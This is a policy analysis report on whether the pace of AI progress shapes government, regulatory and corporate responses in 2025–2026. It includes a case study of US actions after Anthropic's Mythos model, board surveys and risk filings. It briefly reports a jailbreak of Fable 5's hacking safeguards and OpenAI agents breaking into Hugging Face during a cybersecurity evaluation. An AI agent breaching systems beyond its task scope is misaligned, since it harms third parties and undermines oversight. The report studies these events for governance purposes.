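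In 2025, by contrast, the US government was removing rules while time horizons were growing 10- to 17-fold a year, by METR's estimates for models since 2024. The order that Trump revoked had included reporting requirements for advanced models. The order that replaced it aimed at American dominance in AI and fewer barriers to innovation. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed at a summit in Paris. In December, Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

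The 2024 election explains the timing of the American turn better than any change in the models does. This is strong evidence that faster progress doesn't automatically produce stricter rules, but weaker evidence against any link between progress and urgency, because a government that thinks it is in a race may respond to rapid progress by removing obstacles to AI development. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an opinion article published by Just Security in April 2026, says the administration had not seriously considered regulating the most powerful systems because it was focused on beating China. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that Stanford HAI describes as comparable in ambition to the Manhattan Project. The programme clearly shows urgency, but that urgency could come as much from the technology's value as from its rate of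 improvement.

American states kept legislating while the same models were in the news. California offers the best case that AI capabilities influenced legislation before 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. In between, an expert report he had commissioned warned of "irreversible harms", including biological and nuclear misuse. However, SB 53 was also much less demanding. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Newsom may have become more worried, or he may have preferred the milder bill.

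SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which also centres on disclosure, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

Other states scaled back their plans to regulate AI. Texas removed most of the duties on private companies from its AI bill before passing it in 2025. Colorado postponed its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination and later replaced it, according to a legal briefing cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

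### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and border control. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months, they would grow about 13-fold during the shorter delay of 16 months.

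The reasons in the regulation are administrative. Technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. The Commission wanted the standards to be ready before the duties began. An official who feared fast progress could have argued instead that late standards were a reason to apply simpler rules sooner.

Even so, the delay is weaker evidence against the speed claim than it first appears, because high-risk duties mostly concern what employers, schools and public authorities do with AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that the amendments did not postpone the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A European official could therefore be very worried about frontier models and still see no harm in giving recruitment agencies another 16 months to comply.

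The episode also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while the delay took about eight months. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and it was in force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. In a Council of the EU statement, a Cypriot minister praised the agreement as proof that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed".

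The same regulation adds a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. According to its preamble, the spread of "nudification" apps had created an "urgent need" for it. Here legislators did tighten the law because of what the technology could do, but the urgency came from a harm already happening.

### Does attention move in jumps?

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner offer an explanation for why attention might follow progress so loosely. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argue that governments can deal with only a few problems at a time and therefore neglect most warning signs until the pressure becomes too great. As a result, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot at once. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies one common trigger for these large changes, the "focusing event". This is a sudden,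 unusual and harmful event, such as an oil spill or an earthquake, that officials and the public learn about at the same time.

If this is right, steady exponential progress could have little political effect for years and then a large effect within a month. A weak link between the yearly pace of AI progress and yearly political attention would therefore not prove that speed is irrelevant. But the timing of the political response would depend on the event that triggered it, so a planner could not predict that timing from a capability trend.

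Early AI policy fits the idea well. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) attributes several policy changes to prominent incidents of discrimination, secrecy or surveillance, including the backlash against an algorithm used in British visa decisions. The release of ChatGPT fits less well. It was sudden and drew wide attention at once, but it was not a disaster, and it alarmed people mainly because of what might come next.

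The number of witnesses in Congress rose sevenfold in 2023 and then fell somewhat, as expected. The number of state laws jumped a year later, which makes sense because bills take time to pass. Parliamentary speeches seem to have grown more steadily, by about a fifth a year. But Chueri and Törnberg's speech data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they would miss most of any jump it caused.

Political attention can also fade after a burst of activity. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that this sometimes happened in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI policy, when players took strong action on safety early, and warns that real governments might become complacent in the same way. The United States changed course only months later, but it took a new president to do it, so complacency was probably not the main cause.

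A jump is easy to find after the fact in a short series of yearly figures. A stricter test would be to specify in advance which kinds of event should matter and then look at monthly or weekly counts. April 2026 would be a good place to start. That month Anthropic revealed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chueri and Törnberg's data also end that month.

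## Case study: government decisions from April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the general public. US officials reacted the same day, and the government then changed course several times before mid-July. Most of these decisions have exact dates, so we can ask what officials had seen before each one and what reasons they gave for it.

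### The bank briefing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of the thousands of serious flaws the model had found. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The second had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

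Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software first. One reason it gave was that, because of "the rate of AI progress", it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

That same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), officials arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended.

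Most of what officials knew probably came from Anthropic. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the company had consulted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and privately briefed senior officials before the announcement. None of Anthropic's published examples was specifically about a bank. The closest was an attack on a web browser that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

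The meeting produced no written record or public statement, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone there discussed how fast models were improving. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, later said Bessent had wanted to make sure the banks knew about the cyber risks. Hassett also spoke of "a sense of urgency". Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that threats to the payment system had led Bessent to worry about AI before Mythos, and that Mythos and similar models then increased the pressure.

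Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders about Mythos on Friday 10 April. The American officials, who had private briefings, acted three days earlier, as we would expect if inside information mattered. But the gap is small, and by Friday the Canadians could also read about the meeting in Washington.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. This early version was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

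Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. A gain of six steps seems like ordinary progress, but the same test also produced the first complete takeover of a network, which sounds like a new danger. Steady progress can therefore cause sudden alarm when it reaches an ability that people care about, which makes it hard to separate the speed of progress from the shock of that one ability.

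AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Quinn took this as a reason to doubt the "much-hyped" model. The software developer Simon Willison was more convinced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, he had accepted Anthropic's reason for withholding the model.

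### An executive order, at the second attempt

On 3 May, Bessent told Fox News that the past month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model" and that other companies' models would follow (Penley, 2026). No senior US official came closer that spring to citing the pace of progress as a reason for concern, but he was describing a jump by one model and the prospect of others catching up, not a measured trend.

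Two days later CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. Developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards for these tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. Its new director, Chris Fall, said the expansion came "at a critical moment", according to MeriTalk.

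The same day, Politico reported that the administration was circulating a 16-page draft executive order that included a review of the most capable models before release. On 6 May, Hassett said that future models that could create vulnerabilities should be released only "after they've been proven safe", as new drugs are. That evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, contradicted him and said the government would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, blames the confusion on an administration that had not expected the jump in ability.

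President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with AI company leaders present, but postponed it that day. In the hours before, he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one person as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that build frontier models, but OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor.

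The president signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

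The order's opening section mentions national security concerns raised by advanced AI and abilities that "evolve", but not how quickly those abilities are improving. The order's trigger is a level of hacking ability. Still, a 30-day review is short enough to suit fast progress. At AISI's latest fitted rate, a doubling every 4.7 months, models' cyber time horizon would grow by about 16% during the review.

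### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and met no objection. Both models were offline by the night of 12 June.

The trigger was a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, but the White House learned of it partly by chance. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials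 that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. His letter covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it cut off everyone. The order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview.

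Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The government may also have suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to unnamed Semafor sources cited by Fortune (2026). Nobody has published evidence for this.

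Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the demonstration was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has not published them.

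Talks lasted nearly three weeks. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

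### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, two policy researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, describe the restriction as a bar on release, but OpenAI presented it as a request the company had agreed to.

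In this case, officials had seen the model itself, or at least a preview of its abilities, and nobody had reported a jailbreak. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI was open about its progress in hacking, where the flagship version of GPT-5.6 had made its strongest gains, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the staggered release would also give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got access.

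OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. The restrictions on OpenAI lasted until July, though some accounts say those on both companies ended in June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) dates the decision to lift them to 7 July, after further tests by CAISI, with the public launch two days later. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying companies did not need it. That is correct under the June order, but after what had happened to Fable 5, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

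### From the July statement to the December bills

The clearest appeal about the pace of AI progress in this period came in July, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make AI abilities grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing such research, so that society could gain time if it chose to. They argued that competition stopped any single company or country from slowing down alone.

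The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". People like Rahtz see more of the evidence than most officials do, so their concern supports the idea that the measurements are alarming. However, signing was voluntary, so the list leaves out employees who were not worried.

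*UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) reported on 1 July that a United Nations panel wanted better safeguards for AI, which the panel called "neither inherently good nor bad".

Later in July, according to METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October, David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, according to Digital Market Reports. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in September, which prompted the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*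 (2026). These voluntary commitments still depend on competitors making and keeping them.

The United States also began talking to China about AI. After a summit in September, it announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. So far the talks have increased contact between the governments but produced few commitments that anyone could check.

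On 4 December, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
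| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The last of these, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, is the most direct evidence that legislators are worried about speed, because it would make no sense as a response to one dangerous model. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.3 months, they would grow about 18-fold before the regulator could use most of its powers.

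### What moved officials

For the decisions between April and June, the immediate triggers are fairly clear.

| Date | Decision | Best-supported trigger | Officials' public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Bank briefing | Anthropic's account of one model | Cyber risks to banks |
| 5 May | More CAISI testing agreements | Unclear | Need for measurement at "a critical moment" |
| 21 May | Order postponed | Calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Lead over China |
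| 2 June | Order signed | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Innovation and national security |
| 12 June | Export controls | Amazon's warning about a jailbreak | Use by foreign military intelligence |
| 25 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Preview of the model's abilities | Security concerns |

Alarm about hacking explains this sequence of decisions better than a general rise in capability does. Officials repeatedly brought up hacking, and an administration official told Axios that models below Mythos's level were not national security threats. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the cyber doubling time in February, but the US officials quoted here acted when they heard about a particular model, and none of them mentioned the estimate.

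The speed of AI progress still mattered indirectly, because it determined how long defenders had before other developers caught up. Eleven weeks after the April announcement, GPT-5.6 reached what officials regarded as Mythos's level. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, had recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If open-weight models had been several years behind, Bessent and Powell could have left the matter to ordinary bank inspections.

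By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bailey says Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April than in the previous 15 months. But catching up was irrelevant to the export controls, because the government was trying to stop the release of a model that already existed.

Incidents can't explain the decisions of April and May, because there had been no known attack with Mythos. The jailbreak comes closer to an incident, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and its harm was hypothetical unless the reports about the China-linked group were right. The July break-in came after all the decisions in the table, but it clearly affected later action. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate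 safeguards.

Publicity is harder to rule out. Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos Preview, supplied the first evidence of its abilities and briefed the officials who then warned the banks. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so attention was valuable. But the administration was unlikely to help Anthropic market itself. In March, the Defense Secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. AISI's tests also confirmed that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. Publicity probably affected how quickly the news spread, but the change in ability that worried officials was real.

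Officials cited rivalry with China both to loosen and to tighten AI policy. Trump cited it when he postponed the order, and three weeks later Lutnick cited Chinese military intelligence when he restricted Anthropic's models. The rivalry helps explain why the June order was voluntary, and why Bessent described his task as balancing innovation and safety while keeping America's lead. Because it could justify either kind of decision, it does not explain why each happened when it did.

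Personal access may have shaped the details more than any of these factors. Three men talked Trump out of signing an order, and a chance remark on a call led to the removal of two models within about a day. Better measurements of AI progress would not have made either event much easier to predict.

### Too much, too little or too improvised

The case that the government overreacted rests mainly on the June ban. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

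The critics had a strong point about the demonstration. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, finding them did not prove that anyone had unlocked capabilities unique to Mythos. Officials could reply that a method which exposes minor flaws might later expose serious ones, and that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. Outsiders can't settle this without the government's test results. The access restrictions are easier to criticise, because fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence services doesn't explain why Canadians, or Anthropic's foreign staff, should lose access.

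The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or source code. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers worried about how readily the government would intervene again.

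Other critics thought the government had done too little. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the draft order had disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it. The version signed in June lets developers refuse tests, though in practice they may not feel free to do so. One person told Axios that the ban had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House. That gives the government considerable power over releases, but companies can't know in advance what standard their models have to meet.

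The June order also focuses on models that developers are about to release. Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos* that companies often use their most capable models internally first, and that CAISI's testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for the public. A review before release would do little about an accident during a company's own tests, such as the one in July.

Unlike the officials, Rosen and Covino explicitly base their argument on the rate of progress. They cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months and call Mythos "one signal in a broader trajectory". They want Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year. Bailey also thinks the government's main problem is a lack of capacity, which the government partly caused itself. Trump had revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office, and labelling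 Anthropic a security risk made it harder for the company to tell officials what was coming.

This third criticism explains more than the other two, because a government without an agreed process can easily do too little one week and too much the next. But a shortage of technical skill is only part of the problem. According to Anthropic, US government testers and AISI had both helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The government then withdrew the model within a day of Amazon's call. It had access to expertise, but it had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a withdrawal, and no settled rule about which agency should decide.

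Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, call the result "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to notice. They fear it will discourage companies from disclosing risks. If a developer found that its next model could help people make biological weapons, and no law required a report, its executives might remember what happened to Anthropic and keep quiet.

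They also consider Mythos a relatively easy case because defenders with early access could repair software in weeks. Vaccines, protective equipment and surveillance for new pathogens take much longer to prepare, so a government would have to start preparing for biological threats before it had seen the dangerous model.

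## Company boards and investors: filings, surveys and share prices

Most of the government decisions of 2026 followed news about a particular model. Company directors and investors have also given AI more attention, and they leave regular records in annual filings, survey answers and share prices. The speed of AI progress is only one possible reason. Companies have also been adopting AI, lawyers have been warning them about lawsuits, and investors care about what AI costs and who profits from it.

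### Annual reports

Companies listed in the United States disclose risks that could hurt investors in Form 10-K, an annual report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The Conference Board, a think tank with business members, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, name AI as a risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025 (The Conference Board, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). It was 58% in 2024 (Vien, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, 2025). The 72% in Vien's title comes from filings available by 15 August 2025, and the 83% from data up to December.

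The faster AI progress of 2025 and 2026 can't explain most of the increase, because most of it came earlier. The share rose by 71 percentage points in two years, 46 of them by 2024. Large companies mostly file in February or early March, so they wrote most of their 2024 reports at least six months before the first reasoning models came out.

The share of companies naming AI as a risk had less room to grow once it reached 58%, which could by itself explain the later slowdown. The odds, meaning the ratio of companies that named AI as a risk to those that did not, have no upper limit. They were 0.14 in 2023, 1.4 in 2024 and 4.9 in 2025. They therefore grew tenfold in the first year and 3.5-fold in the second, so the early rise was faster on this measure too.

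Other counts show the same timing. In August 2024, *The number of Fortune 500 companies flagging AI risks has soared 473.5%* (Ma, 2024) reported a nearly sixfold rise among the largest US companies by revenue.

The Conference Board's definition of AI includes robotics and other automation, which large companies had used for years. Far more than 12% of them must therefore have had some AI to worry about in 2023. A likely reason for the jump is that ChatGPT made investors expect to read about AI.

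Legal caution probably explains much of the rest. The lawyer Lee, in *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and says that companies often look at what their peers write. A warning is easy to add, and a company that leaves it out may have to defend the omission in court if something goes wrong. Boasting about AI is riskier. Morrison (2026), in *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*, describes a rise in warnings about legal risks from AI alongside SEC enforcement against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI. Nearly a third of the companies that mentioned AI in their 2022 filings discussed it only as an opportunity, but by 2025 just 4% did, according to the news site CIO Dive.

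The risks companies describe are mostly about AI that works badly. In The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), the most common risk is harm to reputation, which 38% of companies named. Within that group, 45 companies cited projects that fail to deliver, 42 cited mistakes in customer-facing products, and 24 cited privacy. A company alarmed by rapid progress would have more reason to worry about AI that works well, because it could help rivals overtake the company and criminals break into its systems.

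AISI measured rapid AI progress in cybersecurity, but the share of companies naming AI-related cyber risks was 20% in both 2024 and 2025. Only 40 companies, about 8% of the index, described AI as making attacks larger or more sophisticated.

The 20% is uncertain because researchers disagree about what to count. The Autonomy Institute found cyber threats from AI in about two in five S&P 500 filings, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*, which is twice The Conference Board's share. Companies also describe cybersecurity in a separate part of the 10-K, and may see no need to repeat it under AI. But they can change their wording quickly. The number of S&P 500 companies mentioning bias in AI rose from 70 to 146 in one year, according to another Autonomy Institute finding cited in Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*. Bias is a common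 ground for lawsuits, so the increase looks more like legal caution than a response to better models.

All these filings predate the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Most large companies will next rewrite their annual list of risks in early 2027. If the percentage naming AI-enabled attacks then jumps while the other percentages barely change, boards will probably have reacted to what the models can do.

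### Oversight and expertise

Companies have been much quicker to name AI as a risk than to describe how their boards oversee it. For *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote their shares, examined what 3,048 US companies had disclosed by January 2026. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed that the board or one of its committees oversees AI, 275 (9%) acknowledged having an AI policy, and 481 (16%) had at least one director with specialised AI skills.

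The 8% is not directly comparable with The Conference Board's 83%, because ISS included thousands of smaller companies. But even if all 245 companies were in the S&P 500, they would make up only half of it. About 415 S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk, so at least 170 of them disclosed no board oversight. Some of those boards may discuss AI regularly without mentioning it in public documents. ISS's conclusion that the use of AI is outpacing its governance is plausible, but its data cover only what companies disclose.

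Estimates of directors' AI expertise are also low, and differ partly because definitions vary. The Conference Board found that companies disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) gives 5%, up from 1% in 2022. EY used a looser standard, counting directors whose AI "experience" the company cites in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before voting at the annual meeting. EY's data also run later, to July 2026.

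A board needs only one or two directors with AI experience, so 5% of directors is not as low as it sounds. An S&P 500 board has about 11 members, which makes 5% roughly one director for every two boards. By EY's count, the share of S&P 500 boards with one or more directors whose AI experience the company mentions rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026.

Some of this rise may come from companies newly mentioning AI experience that their directors already had, since investors told EY that they wanted a clearer view of how boards oversee AI. Even so, the number grew far more slowly than the number of risk warnings. This doesn't prove that boards are unconcerned, because directors usually serve for many years and board membership changes slowly.

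Shareholders have not pushed boards very hard on AI. They filed 24 proposals about it in 2026, up from 18 in 2025, according to The Conference Board. Total shareholder proposals fell by 20% over the same period, so AI's share rose, but it started very small. Investors most strongly supported proposals on energy, water and data. These issues arise from building and using AI, and they would matter even if the models stopped improving.

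### What directors tell surveys

In the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% of responding US public company directors said their full board had set aside agenda time for AI. A director could answer yes if the board had held just one long session on it. The question had 146 respondents, so sampling error alone is about eight percentage points in either direction.

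Fewer boards had gone beyond discussion. 49% had assessed the risks of AI, 23% had checked where their company was using it, and 6% had set metrics for management's reports. Directors without such metrics have little way of knowing whether their company's AI is improving quickly.

Boards do seem to be giving AI more agenda time. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) also reports that 62% of boards at unlisted companies set aside agenda time for AI, compared with 23% in 2023. But the 2023 figure counts respondents who said AI featured regularly in board conversations, a stricter standard than setting aside time, so the real increase was probably smaller.

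Regular discussion is much less common. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) draws on a survey the consulting firm ran with BoardProspects, a recruitment service for directors, in the last quarter of 2025. A smaller survey by Deloitte found that AI was on the agenda of every regular board meeting at 13% of mid-sized public companies and at none of the large ones. At 70% of the large companies, the board discussed it only as needed. Deloitte's respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who prepare board agendas and should know what is on them. Protiviti's survey included executives and covered companies worldwide, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap.

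In a Protiviti survey, 63% of organisations reporting a high return on AI discuss it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting a low return. Protiviti says that companies whose boards have AI as a standing item are much more likely to get strong returns from it. But the strong returns could easily be the cause, since a company whose AI projects are going well has more to discuss. The respondents also rated their own returns.

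All these agenda figures come from before April 2026. In NACD's survey of October and November 2025, directors ranked economic conditions above AI as an influence on their company's performance (van der Oord and Sikora, 2025, *Boards Shift Their Focus to Execution*). On adopting AI, 76% said investment in it would definitely or probably be part of their company's growth strategy for 2026, and most reported only slight or moderate success in using it to become more efficient.

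Surveys published later in 2026 put more emphasis on keeping up. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that boards expect "keeping pace" with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. No other survey of directors comes as close to naming speed as a concern. But directors could mean the pace of the models, of competitors adopting them, or of new rules. NACD and the accounting firm BDO also surveyed different people and asked different questions, so AI's apparent rise from ranking below the economy to the top of the list may not be a real change.

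PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September 2026, covers about 600 directors of US public companies. Of these, 71% said their board needed to strengthen its AI skills, far more than the share who had such skills in any count of disclosures. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise in subjects such as AI very important when choosing a new director, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, adds that directors think poorly of the information they get about their company's AI strategy.

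Directors' worries differ from those in the filings. When PwC asked directors which AI risks concerned them most, 69% chose a category combining cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property, followed by 44% who chose spending without a clear return. In The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives, released in April, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, more than any other risk. The filings may therefore understate how much companies worry about hacking. The Conference Board's results came out two weeks after Mythos Preview, so many of those executives probably chose cybersecurity before they heard of the model.

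In July, the insurance broker WTW also found AI rising on board agendas. In *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026*, Ruiz (2026) attributes the rise to errors, fraud and weak governance. As in the filings, most of these concerns are about AI going wrong or people misusing it.

The sponsors of these surveys sell help with the problems they measure, which gives them a reason to publicise gaps in boards' knowledge.

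| Survey | Date | Respondents | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD, public companies | Published July 2025 | 146 people serving US boards | Membership and training for directors |
| Protiviti | October–December 2025 | 772 directors and executives worldwide | Consulting; its partner recruits directors |
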